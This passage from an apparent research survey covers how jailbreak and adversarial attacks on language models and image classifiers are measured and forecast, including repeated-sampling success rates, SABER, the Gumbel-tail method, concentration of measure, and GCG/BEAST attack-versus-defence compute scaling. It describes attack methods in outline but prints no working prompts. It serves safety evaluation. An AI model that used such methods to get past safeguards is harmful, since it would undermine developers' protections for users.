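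Researchers face the same difficulty when they score an attack. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in every 1,000, then after 1,000 attempts at each request it will report a success on 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues checked flagged replies by hand because of this risk, but they counted incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information. Some of their successes would therefore not have given an attacker everything they wanted. In Biroli's experiments, one automated judge flagged 4.4 per cent of replies as unsafe and another flagged 0.3 per cent of the same replies. A human audit confirmed 14 per cent of the first judge's flags and 79 per cent of the second's.

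A prompt that succeeds once after thousands of attempts often fails when it is sent again. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text prompt another 100 times, the prompts produced harmful replies only about 30 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 15 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such prompts are still worth saving, because one that works 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of working at least once in ten tries. But the researchers found no clear link between the changes that made a prompt work and the content of the request, so a saved prompt gives little guidance on how to get an answer to a different request.

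Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak had to work on more than one attempt. They also made up the loss with a method that generates more consistent jailbreaks, so an attacker who puts in more effort can regain some of the lost reliability.

How reliably an attack must work depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants one piece of dangerous information needs to succeed only once. Someone who needs ten answers in a row, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, will get them all about six times in a million if a single refusal ends the attempt. If they can retry each step separately, getting all ten takes about 33 attempts on average.

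## Can a small test forecast failures at a much larger scale?

A developer may test a chatbot on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. If the test queries cause no failures, the developer still can't tell whether far more queries like them would cause one. Several research groups have tried to forecast this by measuring how likely each test query was to cause a failure, rather than only recording whether it did.

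### The Gumbel-tail method

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its forecasts on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a query 99 times in 100 and gives harmful help once, the elicitation probability is 1 per cent. A tester who sends the query once will probably see a refusal.

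Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method measures how fast the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows, and assumes that it will keep rising in the same way. It starts by turning each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, so a forecast score always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them:

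log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores. Among n queries, the highest score should be close to the score that only one query in n exceeds. Calling that score Q(n) and putting it into the line gives:

log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints the solution with log n − b in place of log n + b, which does not follow from the line before it. Converting the score back into a probability gives a power law in n:

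−log(highest p) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 per cent. The values of −log p are then 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in queries reduces −log p by a third. If the pattern continues, −log p falls to 3.1 for 10,000 queries and 2.0 for 100,000, so the highest probabilities would be about 5 and 13 per cent. With the printed sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would instead be 99 per cent.

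Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability among n queries the worst-query risk. They use the same line to forecast the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one of n queries, each sent once, produces the behaviour. That chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce the behaviour, because small chances add up over many queries.

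### Why the line might be straight, and what could bend it

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of a growing sample. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families. One of them is the Gumbel family, in which the share of values above x is

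1 − exp(−e^(−(x − c)/s))

where c and s are constants that set its position and spread. For large x, this is almost exactly e^(−(x − c)/s), and the logarithm of that is a straight line with slope −1/s.

The theorem doesn't determine which family the scores belong to. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with language model training, where prediction error falls as a power of the effort put in. They reason that drawing more queries and keeping the best is another form of effort. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove it.

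The line can also bend within the Gumbel family. The maximum of a sample from a bell curve approaches a Gumbel distribution too, but the logarithm of the curve's tail keeps getting steeper, so a straight line fitted near the start of the tail gives forecasts that are too high further out. Forecasts will also be too high if no query of the kind tested can push the elicitation probability past some ceiling.

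A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a phrasing that causes a failure half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 5 per cent chance of including such a query, while a set of 90,000 has about a 99 per cent chance. If the test misses the phrasing, its ten highest scores carry no information about it, and the forecast will probably be far too low.

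### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information. The researchers divided the queries into small tests of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. For four Anthropic models, they compared forecasts from the small tests with the results of the simulated deployments. In most experiments, they used a single fixed sentence containing the harmful information as the unwanted behaviour, because they could read its probability directly from the model without sampling replies.

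The researchers compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all the test queries follow a bell curve. The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal forecast.

The paper's introduction separately reports that 86 per cent of misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. This figure describes one combination of test size and deployment size.

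Some of the misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. If the 72 per cent figure covers the same forecasts as this average, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The table gives the average error, in orders of magnitude, for the smallest and largest tests:

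| Queries in the test | Method | Error at 10,000 queries | Error at 90,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Gumbel-tail | 2.15 | 1.33 |
| 100 | Log-normal | 2.10 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | Gumbel-tail | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | Log-normal | 2.03 | 2.51 |

With 100 test queries, the Gumbel-tail method was no better than the log-normal fit at forecasting failures in a deployment of 10,000 queries. In a test that small, the ten highest scores are a tenth of the data, so they barely qualify as a tail. The results for deployments of 90,000 queries rest on fewer forecasts, because 100,000 queries can be split into only one test set and one deployment of that size.

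The true values were usually below the straight line's forecast and above the bell curve's. This would happen if the real tails bent downwards, but less than a bell curve fitted to the whole test does.

A model can word harmful help in many ways, so the probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of it. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query and checked them for a key term. When no query in the test had an elicitation probability above 50 per cent but at least one in the larger set did, the method forecast this correctly 75 per cent of the time. Its forecasts in these cases were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 57 for reusing the highest probability from the test.

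The researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether an attacker with a fixed budget should use many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. Their accuracy rose to 79 per cent when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Measuring very small probabilities

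Sampling enough replies to measure an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard way of estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity so that harmful replies become common. They then sample from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

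Estimated probability = average of h(x) · p(x) / q(x)

Here x is a reply, h(x) is 1 if a judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the reply's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe model.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies and the unsafe version once in ten. A sample of 500 replies from the original will usually contain no harmful ones. A sample of 500 from the unsafe version will contain about 50, and if each counts as a thousandth of a reply, the estimated rate for the original is 1 in 10,000. In tests on open models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

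They also sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of requests, but at least one of the 10,000 samples was harmful for 74 per cent. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 per cent. Some of this increase may come from errors by the judge, which has more chances to mark a harmless reply as harmful when there are more samples.

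The ranking of the models also changed with more samples. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B did up to about 1,000 samples per request, but to more requests beyond that. Biroli's model had implied that a short test could misrank two victim models in this way.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to make them more effective. These small changes often shifted the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, went from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the most harmful rewording. A low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently.

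Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were close. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the set being forecast was little more than twice the size of the set used to make the forecast. The split was also random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both sets.

The method fills a gap in Jones and colleagues' work because it can estimate the probability that a model gives any reply a judge would call harmful, rather than one fixed sentence. But it needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed commercial model.

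### SABER

An attacker with a list of harmful requests may want to know what share will succeed after many attempts at each. That share depends on the hardest requests, unlike worst-query risk, which depends on the most effective queries. Feng and colleagues built SABER to forecast the share from a small number of attempts.

SABER assumes that the chance of success per attempt, p, varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to

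p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1)

A tester tries each request n times and counts the successes. SABER then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Under this fit, a request that failed in all 100 tries can still have a small probability p of succeeding. A simpler forecast that used each request's observed success rate would set p to zero.

For a large number of attempts N, the Beta assumption leads to a power law like the one Schaeffer and colleagues derived:

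Share unbroken after N attempts ≈ (share unbroken after n attempts) · (n/N)^α

If 40 per cent of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16 per cent should remain after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER with three attacks, two victims and two judges, using 159 requests. From 100 attempts per request, it forecast the share broken after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler forecast. In five of the 12 combinations the true share was above 98 per cent, which left little room for large errors. The largest miss was about 6 points, a forecast of 82.5 per cent against a true figure of 88.6. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, so a developer who relied on them would more often have been slightly too confident than too cautious.

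They also ran the calculation in reverse to forecast how many attempts an attacker would need to break 95 per cent of requests. Using 200 attempts per request, SABER forecast 466 in one case where the true number was 484, and 382 in another where it was 320.

Which attack worked better depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that weakens refusals. By 15 attempts, the random changes were ahead. After 1,000, they had succeeded on 93 per cent of requests, compared with 75 per cent for ADV-LLM, as scored by the same judge. Comparing the attacks on one attempt each would therefore have underrated the one that was more dangerous to this model over many attempts.

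Under the Beta assumption, every request eventually breaks with enough attempts. Feng and colleagues note that some requests may be impossible to break with a given attack, in which case the curve levels off below 100 per cent. A small test can't show whether this is the case, because a request with a tiny chance of breaking on each attempt looks almost the same as one that can never break.

### A forecast that failed

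Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran into trouble with a forecast of this kind in *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026). The paper reports an attack on three open models protected by a published defence, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. The share of requests broken was still rising at 100 attempts, so they fitted a Beta distribution to estimate the share at 1,000. Because many requests had never broken, they added a group with no chance of success.

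| Victim | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted curve at 100 attempts | Forecast for 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.0% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

For all three models, the fit predicted that 1,000 attempts would break a smaller share than the attack had already broken with 100. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the fit carried no information about larger budgets, and they declined to make claims beyond 100 attempts.

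They blame the shape of the data. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt and a long tail broke only rarely, and they say a single Beta curve could not represent both clusters of success probabilities. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the fit was proportionally worst on Gemma. The attack succeeded there only 22 times in 10,000 attempts, so no request can have broken on nearly every attempt.

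The fitting method may be partly responsible for the failure. Zhang and colleagues chose the curve by matching summary statistics such as the average, which a few easily broken requests can dominate, while SABER uses the full set of counts. SABER's preferred version also starts from the measured share, so it could not have forecast a fall below 67 per cent, but it would still have needed a reliable α to forecast how much further the share would rise. The failure is therefore not a direct test of SABER, but it shows that a Beta curve can fail badly on real attack data. Zhang and colleagues discovered the failure by comparing the curve with results they already had, and anyone making such a forecast can do the same.

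### More of the same attack

All these methods assume that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who never changed their queries in response to the model, and they left adaptive attackers for later work. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but checking this would require generating that many.

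Feng and colleagues also warn that α and β apply only to one combination of attack, victim, judge and set of requests. Their results show how much the attack matters. After 1,000 attempts per request against GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM had succeeded on 75 per cent of requests, while Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to devise jailbreak strategies, had succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent. A tester who had only ADV-LLM and made 100 attempts per request would have forecast 74 per cent at 1,000, which is accurate for ADV-LLM but far too low for an attacker with Jailbreak-R1.

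The same limit would have applied to KataGo. A forecast based on its games against ordinary opponents could have estimated how often it would lose to more opponents like them, but not how often it would lose to the adversary, because ordinary opponents hardly ever built the large rings that the adversary built on purpose.

A developer can reduce the problem by repeating the measurements after release on the queries people actually send. Jones and colleagues suggest this as a form of monitoring, since a steady rise in the highest elicitation probability would give some warning before a failure. This monitoring would give little warning of an attack that works the first time someone uses it.

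Developers can also search directly for inputs that cause failures. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to come up in practice, or miss real ones because it covered the wrong inputs or got stuck. They suggest weighing forecasts and searches against each other when deciding whether to release a model, because the two depend on different assumptions.

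## Why can an error that random tests rarely meet lie close to most inputs?

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues describe an attacker who keeps drawing queries from the same source. An attacker can also start from one input that the system handles correctly and look for a small change that makes it fail. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers. Random changes to a picture may almost never fool a classifier, even when far smaller changes, chosen deliberately, fool it on nearly every picture. This is partly because an input made of many numbers can change in many directions, and a random change moves it only a little way in any one of them.

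### The distance to a flat boundary

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, so each image is a point in a space with one dimension per number. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, that space has 150,528 dimensions. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. A classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label, and makes an error when an image falls in the wrong region.

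Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the simplest case, in which the edge of the wrong region is flat. Suppose it lies at distance D from a correctly classified image. Now add random noise, changing every number independently by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because a move parallel to the boundary never crosses it. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whichever way the boundary faces. The noisy image is an error if that part is larger than D. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The error rate μ is then

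μ = Φ(−D/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

At an error rate of 1 per cent, the boundary is 2.33σ from the input. This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of the noise does. With d dimensions, the squared length of the noise is a sum of d squares that average σ² each, so the noise is nearly always about σ√d long. For an image with 150,528 dimensions, the noise is about 388σ long, and the nearest error lies at only 0.6 per cent of that distance.

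| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Share of noise length, 3 dimensions | Share of noise length, 3,072 dimensions | Share of noise length, 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28σ | 74% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 134% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 215% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 274% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 346% | 10.8% | 1.5% |

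In three dimensions, errors this rare mostly lie further from the input than the noise usually reaches. In 150,528 dimensions, the noise moves the input 388σ in total, but typically only about σ towards the boundary. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can make the whole change in that direction.

The table also shows that a lower error rate helps little against an attacker. Cutting the rate from one in 100 to one in a million makes random failures 10,000 times rarer, but only about doubles the distance an attacker must cover.

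### How well the formula fits real networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks that classify photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network got 1 per cent of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error by moving the image in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's 2.33σ.

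One example is a photograph of a panda. At a noise level of 0.08, the network labelled 0.1 per cent of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The noise moved each copy about 31 from the original, but the formula puts the nearest poodle error only 0.246 away. This was roughly right, since the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label would do, the attack found a much closer error, 0.024 away, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

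These networks are now old, and Ford and colleagues did not show that later ones follow the same line. They found that errors on noisy images are hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images classified 99.9 per cent of those images correctly, but only 77.5 per cent of new noisy images.

### Curved boundaries

Real boundaries can curve, so the error rate in noise does not determine how far the original image is from the nearest error. Suppose that the image sits at the centre of a ball, and that the network is right everywhere inside the ball and wrong everywhere outside. If the ball's surface is slightly further away than the noise usually reaches, about 1 per cent of noisy copies could still land outside, but the nearest error would be about 390σ away, instead of 2.33σ for a flat boundary. Conversely, a thin spike of errors could reach almost to the image, and noise would hardly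 ever hit it.

A stronger result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality from the 1970s, holds for the noisy copies themselves and covers error regions of every shape. If a fraction μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies fall in the error region, at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of it. For a given μ, errors are farthest away when the region's boundary is flat. In the hollow ball, a typical noisy copy is about 1.6σ from the wall, although the original image is 390σ from it.

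Ford and colleagues found an exception to the flat case. After training on attacks, a network that reads handwritten digits resisted small deliberate changes better but handled noise no better. They attribute this to a boundary that was not flat.

### Concentration of measure

Mathematicians call the effect behind these results concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any region that is not extremely small. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap that covers 1 per cent of the surface begins 98 per cent of the way from the equator's plane to the pole. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share of the surface begins only about 10 per cent of the way up. Almost all of that sphere's surface lies near the equator, so almost every point is close to the cap.

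In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

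They proved that no classifier can do much better without making fewer errors. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. An error rate of one in 10 million would allow an average distance of about 0.23, not much more than the 0.18 they measured. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances came close to this limit. The networks had not arranged their errors unusually badly. They had errors, and in 500 dimensions that was enough.

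The limit disappears if the error rate is exactly zero. One of the designs was simple enough for the researchers to check directly whether it could make any error. It became perfect when trained on unlimited data. When trained on a million points, it still made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of the 500 numbers that set its boundary were wrong. When the researchers started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Training had improved the average case but made the worst case worse, as self-play can.

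*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a similar result beyond spheres, for every space in which measure concentrates. One such space consists of inputs made of n independent parts, such as a row of coin tosses. If a classifier errs on some fixed share of these inputs, an attacker can push almost any input into an error by changing on the order of √n parts. For an input with 10,000 parts, that is on the order of a hundred changes.

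### Real images are not spread out evenly

These proofs assume that inputs are spread fairly evenly over the space, but photographs are not. Nearly every random list of 150,528 numbers looks like static. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the images in at least one class lie in a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They also proved that one does exist if each class occupies its own small region and the regions are far enough apart. The earlier proofs do not apply to such data because they assume a limit on how densely the images in a class are packed. The paper cites human vision as evidence that robust classification of natural images is possible, but its proof does not provide a general way to build such a classifier.

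"Adversarial Spheres" had already found a similar gap on handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues described a hypothetical error region that would contain 1 per cent of the digits but lie an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. Geometry did not force the errors to be that close, so the cause must be something about the network or its training.

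More recent measurements leave the cause open. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank two sets of photographs and one set of AI-generated images to four sizes and trained 192 networks, each on one set at one size. They estimated the volume each class of images occupies and found it shrinks at least exponentially with the number of dimensions. With those volumes, one of the best-known impossibility results gives a negative minimum probability of attack, which is uninformative.

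Yet larger images were still easier to attack. Between 64-by-64 and 400-by-400 pixels, the average squared change per number needed for 90 per cent success fell by a factor of about 6 on a set of food photographs and more than 20 on the AI-generated images. These figures are for the most robust network at each size. The total distance grew by a factor of between about 1.3 and 2.7, because the larger images have 39 times as many numbers. Enlarging an image together with the change made to it would have multiplied the distance by 6.25, so the attacks on large images were more efficient. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that forcing one particular wrong label took only a little more change than causing any error, and that the extra amount shrank as images grew. They could not tell whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

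*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, also concludes that the result for spheres probably does not explain practical attacks by itself. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that small harmful changes to inputs exist even for convolutional networks with random weights, which suggests that a network can be vulnerable to them without flawed training.

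### What feedback adds

An error can be close to an input and still be hard to find. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) distinguishes whether an error exists within a given distance from whether a particular attack method can reach it with the information it gets along the way.

An example with text shows how much that information matters. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an attacker needs one exact sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10^47 possible sequences, too many to search by guessing. But if the attacker could check each token independently of the others, they would need at most 50,000 trials for each of the ten positions, or 500,000 in all.

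Real attacks fall between these extremes. If tokens had an effect only in pairs, the attacker would need up to 2.5 billion trials for each of five pairs, or 12.5 billion in all. Usually, many sequences work. If one sequence in a billion did, blind guessing would take about a billion trials, regardless of the total number of sequences. The automated attack that Nasr and colleagues describe makes 256,000 queries. A search that small can find a rare string only if it uses the results of early queries to choose later ones.

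Random changes to an input can also miss an error that lies close to it. Suppose a row of 10,000 coins has 5,050 heads, and any row with 5,000 heads or fewer counts as an error. About half of all random rows are errors, and turning over 50 heads would make this row one too. An attacker who turns over 50 coins at random succeeds only if all 50 were heads, which happens less than once in 100 trillion tries, but one who can see the coins can pick 50 heads and succeed on the first try.

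*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves a general version of this for inputs made of independent parts. The attacker in the proof learns only whether each input it tries is an error. It goes through the parts one at a time. At each part, it fills in the later parts at random many times and measures what share of the results are errors. If changing the part would raise that share enough, it makes the change; otherwise it usually leaves the part alone. With high probability, this leads to an error about as close as the theory of concentration guarantees, in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the number of parts. An attacker who must choose every query in advance may need exponentially many.

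An attacker who tries only inputs close to the starting point does no better than one who plans every query in advance, because every answer is "not an error" until the search is over. The successful attacker learns from inputs far from the starting point, where errors turn up by chance often enough to be useful. The error rate therefore matters more than the table of distances suggests. Cutting it from one in 100 to one in a million only doubles the distance to a flat boundary, but an attacker who learns from random errors then needs about 10,000 times as many queries to find the same number.

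A search therefore stalls when it cannot detect partial progress, which is why Uesato and colleagues had to use earlier versions of their robot to learn where to search. Attackers who can see inside a network usually have more information to guide them. The sphere classifier made no errors in 20 million random tests, but an attacker could still use its internal calculations to tell which small moves brought a point closer to an error.

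Hiding the direction an attack follows to find errors can make a system look safer without moving its errors farther from the inputs. Ford and colleagues examined several published image-classifier defences that had stopped standard attacks in this way. The defended classifiers did no better than undefended ones in random noise. Random noise doesn't need a direction, so hiding one could not improve the results.

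### Text has no agreed distance

The argument about flat boundaries does not carry over directly to language. An attacker can replace a token but cannot shift it by a tenth of a per cent, so the bell-curve calculation cannot be applied. Counting replaced tokens gives a rough distance between two texts, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while a complete rewording may preserve it.

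The results of Mahloujifar and colleagues and of Etesami and colleagues do count replaced parts, but they assume that the parts are independent, and the words of a sentence are not. Etesami and colleagues extended their result to sequences in which each part depends on the ones before it. In that version, the later parts change in response to each replacement, so the final sequence may differ from the original in many more places than the attacker changed. The extended result therefore does not show that a few edits to a fixed text would be enough to cause an error.

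The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested give some direct evidence that failures in language can also lie close to ordinary inputs, but no theorem predicts how common this is.

Someone attacking a chatbot can often write any text they like, so they may not care whether it resembles an ordinary request. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore leave distance from ordinary requests out of their analysis. They treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with a share α, and a well-behaved part. If the two parts are different enough, then for any α above zero some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad part alone. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it does not prevent this. The conclusion depends on the mixture fairly describing a real model, which Wolf and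 colleagues could support only approximately in their experiments. It also depends on how much text the model can read, because a small enough α might require a prompt too long to fit.

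## Who gains when attacker and defender both spend more compute?

An attacker needs compute to find an error even when it lies close to an input, and a defender can use compute to make it harder to find. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much each side gained from the compute it used, on language models whose sizes ranged more than a thousandfold.

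### Size alone did not reliably help

Howe and colleagues used two families of models, Pythia and the more modern Qwen2.5. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and all were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

In six of the seven tasks, the model chose between two labels. It had to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful, which was more harmless, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. For these tasks, the attack success rate is the share of the model's correct answers that the attack turned into errors. In the seventh task, Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests.

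All three attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. The simplest tried random sets of ten tokens until one worked or the budget ran out. BEAST built its string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. GCG, the strongest, used the model's internal calculations to choose which token to replace next.

Before any training against attacks, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded on almost 100 per cent of examples against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20 per cent against the largest. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but those models had already had safety training.

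The researchers then put the classifiers through adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90 per cent to below 20, and more rounds brought it below 5. Large models needed fewer rounds than small ones to become equally robust, but more computation in total.

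Training against GCG also protected the models against BEAST. When GCG put its tokens a little before the end of the text, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted the attack when the tokens came at the start.

### How success rises with the attacker's spending

The attack success rate rose smoothly with computation, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues fitted a curve to the odds of success, meaning the success rate divided by the failure rate:

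success rate / (1 − success rate) = 10^b × compute^a

Here b sets the starting level and a sets how quickly extra computation pays off. If a is 0.5, four times the computation doubles the odds, because 4^0.5 = 2. When success is rare, the odds and the success rate are almost equal, so the rate nearly doubles too. The table follows an attack that starts at 1 per cent:

| Computation, compared with the start | Success rate if a = 0.5 |
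|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% |
| 16 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 50.3% |
| 1 million | 91.0% |

Near the top of the curve, the failure rate shrinks in the same way that the success rate grew at the bottom, so quadrupling the compute roughly halves the remaining failures.

A 10,000-fold increase may still be practical because these attacks start from very little compute. Against Pythia models on the spam task, GCG reached 50 per cent success with about a millionth of the compute used to train the model. After a small amount of adversarial training, GCG succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time with the same compute. Larger models usually had a smaller a, so extra compute helped the attacker less, but there were exceptions, such as BEAST on spam, where extra compute helped more against larger models.

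The Go adversary improved much less smoothly, stalling for a long time against search and then improving suddenly. GCG's search for an attack is easier because it can measure at every step whether a change has moved the model closer to an error.

### When both sides double their spending

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope shows how fast the attacker's requirement grows, proportionally, as the defender uses more compute. If the slope is 1, the attacker needs twice as much compute when the defender uses twice as much. If the slope is 0.5, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much when the defender doubles its compute, and ten times as much when the defender uses 100 times as much.

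Every slope was below 1, so if both sides double their compute on a model of fixed size, the attacker gains. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered. The slopes compare growth in compute, not total compute. The defender does adversarial training once, while the plot shows the compute the attacker uses on a single input.

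Larger models favoured the defender. The paper describes the curves as moving up and to the left as models grow, which means that the attacker must use more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. If this trend continues, the paper argues, sufficiently large models "could eventually require more compute to attack than to defend". Some of the extra compute the attacker needs is automatic, since every query to a larger model takes more computation.

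The projection goes well beyond the data. The largest Pythia model had 11.6 billion parameters and went through only five rounds of adversarial training, compared with 60 for the smallest. No model reached the point where defence had the advantage, and the paper does not estimate how large a model would have to be. The experiment also left out separate filters and less compute-intensive forms of adversarial training, either of which might change the slopes.

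OpenAI now runs a similar contest while training its products. Its attacker, GPT-Red, learned by self-play against a group of defender models. It reads the target's replies, drops attacks that fail and develops those that work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, trained with GPT-Red, had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best model from four months earlier on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark. To calculate a slope, one would need to know how much more compute an attacker now needs and how much more OpenAI used for defence.

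### Curves with a ceiling

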